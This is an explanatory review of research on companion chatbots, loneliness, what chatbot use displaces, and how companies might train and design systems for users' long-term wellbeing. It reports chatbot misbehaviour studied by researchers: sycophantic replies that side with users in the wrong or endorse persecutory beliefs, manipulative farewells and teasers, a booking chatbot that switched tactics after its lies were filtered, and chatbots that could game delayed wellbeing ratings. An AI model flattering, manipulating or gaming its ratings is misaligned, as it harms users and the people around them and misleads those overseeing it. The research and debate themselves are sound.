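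The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes another trial, in which its researchers assigned 296 new university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with an AI "friend" designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot improved mood but did no more for loneliness than the journal.

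This seems to conflict with De Freitas's finding that an AI companion works about as well as a person. The difference in timing may explain the conflict. A chatbot can supply the attention a stranger offers in a single chat, but after two weeks the stranger may have become someone to sit with at lunch. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) offer another reason in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* They argue that people benefit from making sacrifices for a friend and working out disagreements, while a chatbot makes only superficial requests of its user.

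By far the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool they liked for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov, 12,365 people took part, half of them in each group. Those in the AI group found their conversations pleasant, but ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

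Because the researchers assigned the conversations at random, a breakup can't explain the result as it could for the heavy users in Fang's trial. The trial is the best evidence so far that personal use of ordinary AI tools can make people lonelier. It can't show how much of the harm comes from the AI, because the control group had no daily task, and thinking about one's personal life every day might make a person gloomier even if they wrote in a notebook instead. Fréget told Fortune that AI conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. A second control group that kept a diary would have helped to test that idea. People who turn to a chatbot because they need it may also react differently from people whom researchers have asked to confide in one.

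In the latest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The people who stopped for fourteen days became less lonely than those who stopped for one, with an estimated effect of −0.10. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the length of the break had no effect. Two weeks after everyone had gone back to using AI, the estimate was −0.16.

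The benefit didn't fade when people started using AI again, which is a little surprising. They may have kept up contacts they had made during the break. They also knew which group they were in, and people who have just given something up for two weeks may expect to feel better. Most importantly, 84.4% of the participants used AI mainly for productivity. If the effect is real, a helpful assistant could make people slightly lonelier even if it never flatters them or pressures them to keep talking.

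### People with few friends

The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots help or harm the people who have the least company. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. About 39% used AI for company. After adjustment for other circumstances, these users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on a short loneliness questionnaire, which normally runs from 3 to 9. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few family and friends to call on, and 0.7 among people with many.

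Among the users, however, those more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier, by about 0.75 points for each point on the dependence scale. Chen and colleagues measured dependence by signs such as distress when the AI was unavailable and difficulty limiting conversations. Two people who talk to a chatbot equally often could therefore differ considerably in how lonely they are.

Research on younger users of the role-play app Character.AI found nearly the opposite pattern. Those with small social networks who turned to companions for emotional support had lower wellbeing, according to a summary of the study in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Diyi Yang, whose lab did the research, told Stanford University (2026) that chatbots don't substitute for human connection and that many people feel lonelier with them.

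Neither survey can show whether chatbots changed people's wellbeing. In Guangzhou, the older people who had learned to use a chatbot may have been livelier or better supported in ways the questionnaire didn't capture. On Character.AI, people may have sought support because their wellbeing was already low. The groups also differ in age, culture and what they do with the software, so both patterns could be real. Users' own accounts vary too. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), from the same Stanford group, one user said a chatbot had helped them manage depression and loneliness, while another said that depending on chatbots was making it harder to seek help from friends, family or professionals.

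People may become dependent on an AI product because it satisfies their needs. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 users of companion-style AI in China. Users whose chats better met psychological needs, such as the need to feel accepted, scored higher for problematic dependence. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, since the dependence questionnaire also asked whether users felt understood by the AI.

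### Delusions and self-harm

Some people have become deluded, or have killed themselves, after long conversations with chatbots. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on these and other harms in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, keeping 119 of the 3,137 articles they started with. Only seven dealt mainly with "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusional beliefs or psychotic symptoms that people connect with chatbot use, and much of that work was theoretical. Another 36 were about dependence on chatbots, which was correlated with symptoms of mental illness, but the correlations don't show which came first.

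A report on a single patient can show that the person talked to a chatbot for weeks, developed a delusion, and received replies that agreed with it, but not that the person would otherwise have stayed well. Someone at the start of a manic episode may talk all night to any person or chatbot that responds, in which case the heavy use is an early symptom. The chatbot could still make the episode worse, which seems quite likely if it keeps confirming a false belief. Diel and colleagues describe the cases in news reports and lawsuits as neither representative nor proof of cause.

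The evidence that chatbots sometimes answer badly is firmer. In several studies, researchers sent chatbots messages like those a patient in distress might write, and compared the replies with clinical standards. The review concludes that the replies often fell short. Sharma and colleagues also found replies that endorsed persecutory beliefs in real conversations with Claude. A bad reply puts the patient at risk, and doctors would correct it without waiting for proof of injury. But we can't tell from the number of bad replies how many people they harm.

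According to Diel and colleagues, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts. Other users seemed worryingly attached to the chatbot. These estimates come from OpenAI's own software, and they don't measure how many people became distressed because of ChatGPT. Any group of several hundred million people will include many who are suicidal, whatever software they use. Still, the number of distressed people who talk to ChatGPT is a good reason to make its replies safe.

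Ordinary trials can easily miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot set off a severe episode in one user in 10,000 each month. A month-long trial with 1,000 users would have about a 10% chance of including even one case. Even the French trial, with about 6,000 people in its AI group, would more likely than not have included none. A trial's average result can therefore be reassuring even if thousands of people among hundreds of millions of users have severe episodes.

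Nobody yet knows how often chatbots cause such episodes, how often chatbot use merely coincides with them, or how many people chatbots have steered towards help in time. To find out, researchers would need to link medical records with chat histories and compare patients with similar people who used chatbots less. Hospitals and AI companies hold these data separately and have good reasons to keep them private.

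### The missing experiment

Most of the convincing evidence of harm concerns chatbot use in general, so it doesn't show whether manipulative design is harmful. Neither the French researchers nor Zhao and colleagues varied whether the AI flattered people, teased them or pleaded with them to stay. If practical help also makes people lonelier, removing every manipulative reply might not reduce that loneliness.

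Fang's study of an engaging voice and Kirk's study of friendly chatbots come closer to testing manipulative design, because the researchers varied the design itself. But a chatbot can be warm without manipulating anyone, so the lack of a clear effect on wellbeing doesn't show that manipulation is harmless either. De Freitas and colleagues did vary manipulative farewells, but they didn't track people's sleep or loneliness afterwards. Vecchione and colleagues cite research on AI sycophancy, one of the techniques in question, in which long exposure was associated with less satisfaction in human contact.

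Interviews can suggest how design affects people, but they can't easily separate its effects from those of everything else in people's lives. Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, some of whom kept diaries for four weeks. The researchers think that constant validation and the lack of natural stopping points deepened people's reliance. Yet many participants had turned to a chatbot because therapy was too expensive or they didn't want to burden their friends. One explained, "Because of cost and everything, I stopped going to therapy." A less manipulative chatbot might have served this person better, but it wouldn't have changed the cost of therapy.

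A direct test would take a companion app that already pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, and remove the pleading for a randomly chosen half of them. This would not expose anyone to additional manipulation for the sake of research. After several months, researchers would compare the two groups' sleep, loneliness, life satisfaction and time with other people, and look separately at users who were lonely or dependent at the start. Companies already run most of such an experiment when they test retention, though Chai's tests lacked questions about how users were doing.

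## Which activities AI use displaces and why that matters

Every hour that Martin spends with his companion app is an hour he doesn't spend on something else. Critics of engaging products think this can make even a pleasant hour a loss. Put exactly, their claim is that an hour of use leaves a person worse off if it is worth less than whatever it replaced:

net value = value of the use − value of the activity displaced

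Suppose an hour chatting with an AI app is worth 4 out of 10 to Martin. On Friday he cancels dinner with a friend to stay in and chat. The dinner would have been worth 7, so the net value is 4 − 7 = −3, even though he enjoyed himself. On Sunday he wakes at three in the morning and can't get back to sleep. Lying awake is worth 1, so chatting instead has a net value of 4 − 1 = +3, although the app behaved the same way both times. With these numbers, the app does Martin more harm than good only if more than half of his chats replace dinners.

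Nobody can score an evening this precisely, but the formula rules out two bad arguments. A critic should compare the chat with what Martin would otherwise have done, which may have been scrolling through his phone, and not with the best thing he could have done. A company can't defend its app by showing that users enjoy it, because enjoyment is relevant to only one of the formula's two terms.

Both values have to include later effects. A dinner helps sustain a friendship, and a chat at 3 a.m. may keep Martin up until five. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Living with AI Companions* that human relationships are reciprocal, so when Martin cancels dinner, his friend loses an evening too, which a calculation that counts only the effects on Martin would leave out.

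### Is anything worth more than the pleasure it gives?

If only pleasure mattered, we could fill in the formula by asking people how they felt. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that other things matter too. He described a machine that could give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do these things, not just feel as if we are doing them. If we are right to refuse, pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a life go well.

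Critics reply that people may refuse for other reasons. They may worry that the machine will break, even when they are assured that it won't, or they may prefer the life they are used to. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by telling students that they had been in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. When the story included nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. Hedonists, who believe that only pleasure is good in itself, also point out that wanting something doesn't prove it is good for us. These criticisms weaken Nozick's argument but don't refute it, since about half of De Brigard's students were willing to give up the only life they knew for a real one they knew nothing about.

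A companion app is a little like the machine, because it makes users feel that somebody cares about them when nobody does. But Martin knows that he is talking to software, and some of what he gets is real, such as a story he writes with the app. De Brigard's result should also make both sides of the dispute cautious, because people who have never used a companion may recoil from the idea for the same reason that a long-time user would hate to give it up.

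John Stuart Mill had tried to keep pleasure at the centre and still explain why some activities are worth more than others. In *Utilitarianism*, he argued that some pleasures are higher in quality, and that we can find out which by asking people who know both. We would therefore ask people who have had both close friends and a long relationship with a chatbot which they would rather keep. That's a sensible test, but when people who knew the higher pleasures chose the lower ones, Mill attributed their choice to weakness or a lost capacity for anything better. A critic could dismiss every preference for the chatbot in the same way, and then no answer could count against the critic's view.

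Other philosophers hold what Derek Parfit called objective list theories, on which things like friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. Perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka say these things are good because the best life develops and uses human capacities. Dinner with a friend would then be worth more than the pleasure it gives Martin, because he has to listen to her, sit through a story he has heard before and remember that she hates mushrooms, and because she is glad he came. Gwen Bradford argues that achievements have to be difficult. On her account, Martin wouldn't achieve much by having a chatbot write his short story.

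These theories don't always count against chatbot use. An hour of practicing Spanish with a chatbot adds to a person's knowledge, and someone who has written two hundred pages of role-play has probably achieved more than someone who spent the same evenings watching television. The usual objection to these theories is that it seems odd to call something good for a person who doesn't want it and gets nothing out of it.

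C. Thi Nguyen describes a loss that people may not notice. Someone starts with a rich but vague value, such as being healthy, and buys a device that offers a simple number, such as steps per day. The number gradually replaces the value, until they are walking on an injured knee to reach ten thousand steps. Nguyen calls this value capture. A language app that counts consecutive days of practice could have the same effect on Martin. After 200 days, he does the easiest exercise just before midnight to protect his streak, and he has stopped reading the Spanish novels he learned the language for. He may well judge his Spanish by the length of his streak. Similarly, a company that set out to make something useful and chose return visits as its measure of success may end up pursuing visits for their own sake.

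### Snobbery, neutrality and earlier alarms

Jeremy Bentham thought that, prejudice apart, the game of push-pin was as good as music and poetry if it gave as much pleasure. People can easily suspect snobbery in lists of higher goods, because professors tend to write them and usually rank reading highly. That suspicion is fair when a critic ranks a chatbot adventure below a literary novel without knowing what either does for the person. It has much less force when the displaced activity is sleep, dinner or phoning one's sister, which nobody needs an education to enjoy.

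A more serious objection is that governments shouldn't take sides about what makes a life good. Many liberals hold this view, including John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin. Rawls imagined someone whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass, and accepted that a good life for this person would be one spent counting grass. A state that taxed companion apps because it considered friendship nobler would violate this neutrality. Joseph Raz rejected neutrality and thought governments could promote valuable ways of life, but critics of chatbots would do better to make a case that doesn't depend on his being right.

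Companies have more freedom than states to favour some ways of living over others, and few people object when a chess club promotes chess. It would be more worrying if a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users steered them all towards one company's view of how to spend their free time. But a company that trains its chatbot for engagement isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever way of life involves the most use of its product.

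The displacement claim is compatible with neutrality if the user supplies both values in the formula. An hour of use is then a loss if the user, on reflection, would rather have done what it replaced. Martin's dinner counts as a loss because he says it does, while a widower who prefers his chatbot to the television it replaced has lost nothing. Many people fall short of their own standards. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, admit that one of them sets up screen-time warnings and then happily dismisses them, while the other deleted email from a phone but keeps logging in through the browser. A regulator can recognise such self-control problems without judging the value of the activities involved.

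This version of the claim also has weaknesses. People may say they value their friends because it sounds better than saying they value an app. Someone whose second-order desires have shifted to fit the habit will report no loss, so it would be wise to ask people what they value both before and after they start using the app. Fewer evenings spent with AI would count as a loss on this version than Mill or Hurka might think. But it is hard to call it snobbish, and a neutral state could act on it.

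Sceptics can also point to a long record of false alarms. Eighteenth-century moralists warned that novels would fill young women's heads with romance and distract them from their duties, a worry that now seems misplaced. The evidence on television gives sceptics less support. Benjamin Olken found in 2009 that Indonesian villages with better reception had fewer community groups and lower attendance at meetings. In 1998 Robert Kraut and others reported that among people in Pittsburgh who had recently gone online, heavier internet users talked less with their families and had shrinking social circles. When the researchers followed up a few years later, most of the harm had faded. This history is a good reason to ask for evidence about chatbots, preferably over several years, but it doesn't show that the current alarm is false.

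### What people did without Facebook

The best experiment on displacement concerns social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. The users also spent less time on other online activities, and more time seeing friends and family and watching television alone.

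Participants' wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. On average, then, an hour on Facebook did slightly less for their wellbeing than the mix of activities that replaced it, even though that mix included solitary television. They were also less politically polarised, but they knew less about the news. Anyone who thinks knowledge is part of what makes a life good has to count that as a loss.

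After the four weeks, these people used Facebook much less than the control group and wanted less money to give it up again. This is close to the evidence that the neutral version of the claim needs, since people who had recently lived both with and without Facebook came to value it less themselves. They are also about as close as economics gets to Mill's judges. But four weeks away weakens a habit, so they may have wanted Facebook less without judging it any differently. The experiment also included only people who were willing to leave Facebook for the money offered.

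### Young men, video games and work

An hour of leisure can displace work as well as other leisure. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) investigated whether better video games had drawn young American men away from their jobs. They used a national survey in which people record everything they did the previous day. These are the weekly averages for men aged 21 to 30.

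| Activity | Hours in 2004–7 | Hours in 2014–17 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 38.4 | 36.6 | −1.8 |
| Recreational computing, including games | 3.3 | 6.1 | +2.7 |
| Television and films | 17.4 | 15.8 | −1.6 |
| Socialising | 7.8 | 7.6 | −0.2 |
| Sleep, meals and personal care beyond seven hours a day | 24.3 | 26.0 | +1.7 |

Games account for 1.8 of the extra hours of computing. The survey doesn't separate video games from board games, and the economists concede that the increase may have come from board games.

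Men who lose their jobs have more time to play, so the rise in gaming might be a result of working less rather than a cause of it. To separate the two, Aguiar and colleagues looked at what groups of young men did with extra free time when, for example, work became scarce in their industry or region. Each 1% of additional leisure was associated with about 2.5% more recreational computing. At that rate, extra free time explains a little over a third of the rise, and they attribute the rest to better technology. They estimate that better technology cut young men's working hours by about 2%, nearly half of the fall in the table. This estimate relies on many assumptions about how people trade work against leisure. The shift towards computing is much more certain, and it was far smaller among women and absent among older men.

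Time spent on television and paid work fell while socialising barely changed, so these figures don't fit the idea that gaming replaces friends. In the economists' model, the men who work less have something better to do, so the displacement benefits them. A critic could answer that a man in his twenties who works less may also learn less and earn less later, or that games are hard to stop playing. Aguiar and colleagues call it an "extremely interesting question" whether some leisure is habit-forming, but their data can't answer it.

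### What chatbots replace

The largest study of chatbots and time use concerns people who mostly wanted to get something done. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) examined browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in ways that also affect their browsing, for instance because somebody has just gone back to college. The economists therefore measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was of a kind that a chatbot could help with. Households with more of this browsing were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later, and the economists used that difference to estimate the effects of adoption.

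Blank and colleagues found that adopting ChatGPT increased the time people spent on leisure sites, raising leisure's share of browsing by about 30 percentage points. Time on productive tasks such as job hunting and studying stayed the same, even counting the time spent in ChatGPT. People mostly opened ChatGPT in the middle of such tasks, and they visited search and news sites less. They conclude that ChatGPT roughly doubled the efficiency of productive tasks online and that people used the time saved for leisure.

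The direction is plausible, but the size is hard to believe. The estimate implies that adopters' leisure browsing more than quadrupled. A household one standard deviation above average in its use of chatbot-friendly sites was only 2.5 percentage points likelier to adopt ChatGPT, so the method multiplies any difference in browsing growth between that household and an average one by about forty. If leisure browsing in the first household had grown about 4% faster for an unrelated reason, that could produce the whole effect. It is also unclear what the extra leisure browsing replaced. If productive time didn't fall, total time at the computer must have risen, but Blank and colleagues had no data on phones or offline activity. The extra hours could have come from phone use, sleep or meals.

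Studies of generative AI at work have found both shorter and longer working hours. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed Korean workers, about half of whom used generative AI for their jobs. It reduced their working time by 3.8%, or roughly an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, and they spent most of the time saved on leisure while at work. But Blank and colleagues cite research in which workers in jobs more exposed to generative AI worked longer hours and had less leisure.

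Companion apps are more likely to displace time with other people. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 of those had stopped using it. Respondents who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and respondents who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

The paper's summary attributes the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing mainly to this loss of human contact, but its numbers don't support "mainly". A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use was 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with people. Multiplying this by the link between that time and wellbeing gives a drop in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations. The remaining association was about 0.06, three times as large, though too uncertain to distinguish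 from zero. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen, and people who already spent little time with others may have had more time for Character.AI.

Trials are better at separating cause from effect. Socialising fell in the trial by Fang and colleagues, but every participant used a chatbot, so the fall may have had another cause. The French trial, which had a control group, is therefore the most direct evidence that personal conversations with AI can displace time with friends and family.

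*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared a companion chatbot with word games that took up about the same amount of time, so it tested the effect of the conversations rather than the time spent on them. On average, the two groups' relationships did not differ. However, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, for better or worse.

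### The apology that doesn't get made

Even a short chat with an AI can displace something important. If Martin has quarrelled with his sister and a chatbot convinces him in five minutes that he was right, he may never apologise. A Common Sense Media survey found that nearly a third of US teenagers had talked to AI instead of people about something serious.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by testing how often chatbots take the user's side. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

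The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or took the forum readers' view. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. People who got support were less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% (about half a point on a seven-point scale) in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

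Participants also rated the supportive replies as better and were about 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. The effect on their willingness to make amends depended on whether the reply took their side, and neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed it. Supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect.

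The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. The forum's readers had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones. Some of those 800 people were presumably in the right and would lose nothing by not apologizing. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone later contacted the person they had fallen out with.

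Myra Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will, over the longer term, lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. That would be a more serious kind of displacement because it would also make every later social occasion a bit harder, but researchers can't test for it with a single conversation.

### Useful products and manipulative ones

Washing machines ended the conversations people used to have at the public wash-house, but nobody accuses the manufacturers of manipulation. A chatbot can also displace other activities by being good at what it does, or it can displace them by manipulating users into staying when they are about to leave. A user might miss dinner either way, but only in the second case does he have a complaint about how the company treated him.

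Most of the evidence supports the view that products people find useful or enjoyable displace other activities. The Facebook experiment compared having an account with not having one, so it did not isolate the effect of the site's tactics. Young men played more because the games had improved. The households in the browsing data mostly used ChatGPT for productive tasks. Like the French trial, these studies did not compare a manipulative product with an honest one.

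There is little evidence that manipulation takes up much of people's time. Judging by the farewell experiment, someone who received the most effective reply every night would lose about ten minutes a week. Chai's reward model probably took up more time, since it made whole conversations longer. But Chai didn't record which activities the extra time came from, and some of the conversations may have been longer because they were more fun.

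Flattery is the technique with the best evidence behind it, because Cheng and colleagues varied it directly and found that it changed what people were willing to do for each other, such as apologize. A chatbot may learn to flatter without any training for engagement, which matters on some accounts of manipulation, but the effect on the person waiting for an apology is the same either way.

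## Designing and training systems that respect users

If the company behind Martin's companion app decided to stop manipulating him, "respect the user's autonomy" would be too vague an instruction to build from. Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues explain in *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025) that designers have to turn a value like autonomy into requirements that fit the product, test a prototype against them, and keep checking after release, because some effects appear only in use. One requirement for Martin's app might be that its reply to a goodnight contains no question and no new topic, which anyone with a transcript can check. The company could set such requirements at every stage of building the app, starting with training.

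### Training on what users think a week later

Chai's reward model scored each reply by the chance that the user would write back. A company could instead score it by the chance that the user will be glad they had the conversation a week later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call on AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term wellbeing. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Answering that the person is probably just busy isn't wrong on any one evening, but repeating it for weeks can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation.

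Suppose the chatbot has drafted two replies, with these invented scores:

| Draft | Chance the user writes back | Chance the user is glad a week later |
|---|---|---|
| "They're probably just busy." | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| "You've asked me this four times this month. What would you do if nothing changed?" | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Chai's method would send the first draft, and the delayed judgement would send the second. A cautious company might mix the two, giving the delayed judgement a weight w between 0 and 1:

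score = (1 − w) × chance of writing back + w × chance of being glad

The first draft then scores 0.70 − 0.30w and the second 0.50 + 0.10w, so the second scores higher only if w is above 0.5. If w is 0.2, the company could truthfully say that it trains on long-term satisfaction, but the user would still get the same reply as before.

Delayed judgements are also scarce. An app learns within minutes whether someone wrote back, but most people ignore a question that arrives a week later. Suppose 2% answer it, and a better version of the chatbot raises the share of positive answers from 50% to 51%. Detecting that difference takes about 40,000 answers, and therefore about two million users, per version. OpenAI has enough users for this, but a small companion app doesn't. Each answer also covers a week of conversation, perhaps 200 replies, and doesn't show which replies helped.

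Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways around this. The least demanding is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as comforting someone without endorsing their version of events. Researchers would first have to show that replies with these features leave people better off. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that led to less regret, which means waiting to see how people feel afterwards.

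In between, a company could train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how it will turn out. The reward for each reply is then the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance that the user will be glad rises from 0.50 to 0.56, the reward is 0.06. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first, so unlike a reward for session length, they give the chatbot nothing extra just for dragging things out. But the predictions can only be as good as the delayed answers used to train the model. The paper proposes these methods but doesn't test them.

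A chatbot could also learn to game delayed ratings by persuading people that it had helped. In the study of Claude conversations, most users who had acted on a false belief kept believing it, so they would presumably have been glad a week later too. A survey of only current users would miss everyone who left in disgust. It would also leave out other people affected by the chatbot's advice, such as Martin's sister, who still hasn't received an apology. Anderson and colleagues therefore want separate limits on harm to other people.

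### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

Developers also write down how their chatbots should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" gives OpenAI wide discretion, because the company decides which time is beneficial and outsiders can't check.

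OpenAI's rule on dependence is firmer than its rule on flattery. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, a section added in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, even if they see it as a companion. Neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can switch off this root-level rule. Avoiding flattery is a default, which users can change by asking. An update in August 2026 clarified how the chatbot should handle relationships with teenagers.

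Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. Anthropic accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection, and wants Claude to help people who rely on it for emotional support find other support as well. Discussing flattery in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell said that it is fine to tell people something hard to hear, though not harshly, because doing so is a way of caring for them.

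OpenAI and Anthropic want much the same thing. OpenAI's fixed rule is easier to test, while Anthropic's standard makes more allowance for people who have good reasons to rely on a chatbot. But Anthropic's standard shares a weakness with every account based on endorsement, because people can come to endorse the habit in question, as Martin endorses his late nights after six months.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow published specifications, cites the flattering GPT-4o update, which went against OpenAI's specification. OpenAI has since begun to publish test results. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the entire Model Spec. The test has 596 short prompts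 for 225 separate points and mostly imitates simple everyday requests, so it could easily miss a habit of encouraging attachment over several months.

OpenAI has tested emotional reliance more directly. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 97% of difficult test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI used the same written guides to train and score the model. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable answers, a good but less dramatic result. Across all the sensitive topics, they agreed only 71–77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how the model would do on a standard it wasn't trained to meet.

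Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, proposes that developers should publish both how they check compliance and how much of it they achieve.

### What the chatbot says

The easiest fix is to accept a user's goodbye with a reply such as "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow." Flourish's clean record shows that a companion app can do this. Developers can also remove teasing. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called teaser-style phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…", but gave no figures for how much remained. OpenAI had published its commitment about users' time months earlier, so the commitment alone had not prevented the teasing.

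An instruction against one technique will not always hold either. If training still rewards approval, Anderson and colleagues expect it to keep counteracting whatever the designers add. For instance, Williams and colleagues trained a booking chatbot that learned a new tactic after they filtered out its lies.

Claims of need are harder to remove completely, because ordinary politeness uses the language of feeling. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post about ChatGPT's design, OpenAI says it wants the chatbot to be warm without seeking emotional bonds or implying that it has an inner life, such as fears of death or romantic interests. One of OpenAI's example answers shows how difficult this is. When a user says they prefer talking to AI to talking to real people, the chatbot replies that it is there to add to the good things people give them, "not replace them", as the rule on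 real-world ties calls for. But it also says it is "really glad" the user enjoys talking to it, and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. A counsellor might ask the same question for good reasons, but Chai's reward model would probably have scored it highly too.

Companies can also reduce simulated intimacy without making a chatbot cold. They may lose little by doing so, since the extra appeal of the friendlier versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial had mostly faded after four weeks. ChatGPT's settings already let users adjust its warmth. Moderate warmth would be a sensible default, and people who want more could ask for it.

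Suggesting a break is a weaker measure. OpenAI has added reminders during long sessions but has offered no evidence that they reduce unwanted use. A timed reminder also can't distinguish the evening when Martin cancels dinner from the night when he can't sleep and the chat does him good.

### Limits and warnings

Martin can make that distinction himself if the app lets him do it in advance. Optional daily limits reduced phone use in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, and a chatbot could apply them more gracefully than a feed. If Martin decides at lunchtime to stop at eleven that night, the chatbot could start ending the story at 10:50. He could still open a different app. A strict cut-off could also end a conversation with someone in distress, so the limit needs an exception for emergencies, though a company could abuse that exception to keep people talking.

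Warnings require more of the user. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, August 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a separate model detects manipulation. The researchers randomly assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 messages to include a dark pattern, such as flattery, a false memory or a biased description of two hotels.

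| Help the group received | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warnings produced a statistically significant improvement over no help. Making people write a reply, which the researchers had expected to work best, had no detectable benefit. The clearest result was in the choice of hotel, where half of the people without help chose the lower-rated, more expensive one, compared with 13% (about 4 out of 30) of those who got dismissible warnings.

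People who recognise manipulation don't necessarily resist it. Participants flagged 14.0% of the chatbot's claims to human experience, a higher rate than for any other pattern, yet followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged only 4.0% of the flattering messages and followed 77.0% of the suggestions that came with those. The dismissible warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. However, following a suggestion isn't always a mistake, since a museum may be worth visiting even if the chatbot used flattery to recommend it.

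These warnings seem to have worked better than the banners about flattery that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, perhaps because they appeared at the moment of the decision and were about a particular message. But roughly four of the 13 or so alerts each person received were for harmless messages. The published results don't cover the choices that followed harmless messages, so the warnings may have made people suspicious of good advice too. Nobody in the study had grown attached to the chatbot, and it never pleaded with anyone to stay, so warnings that helped people resist a hotel recommendation might do little for someone who has had a companion chatbot for two years.

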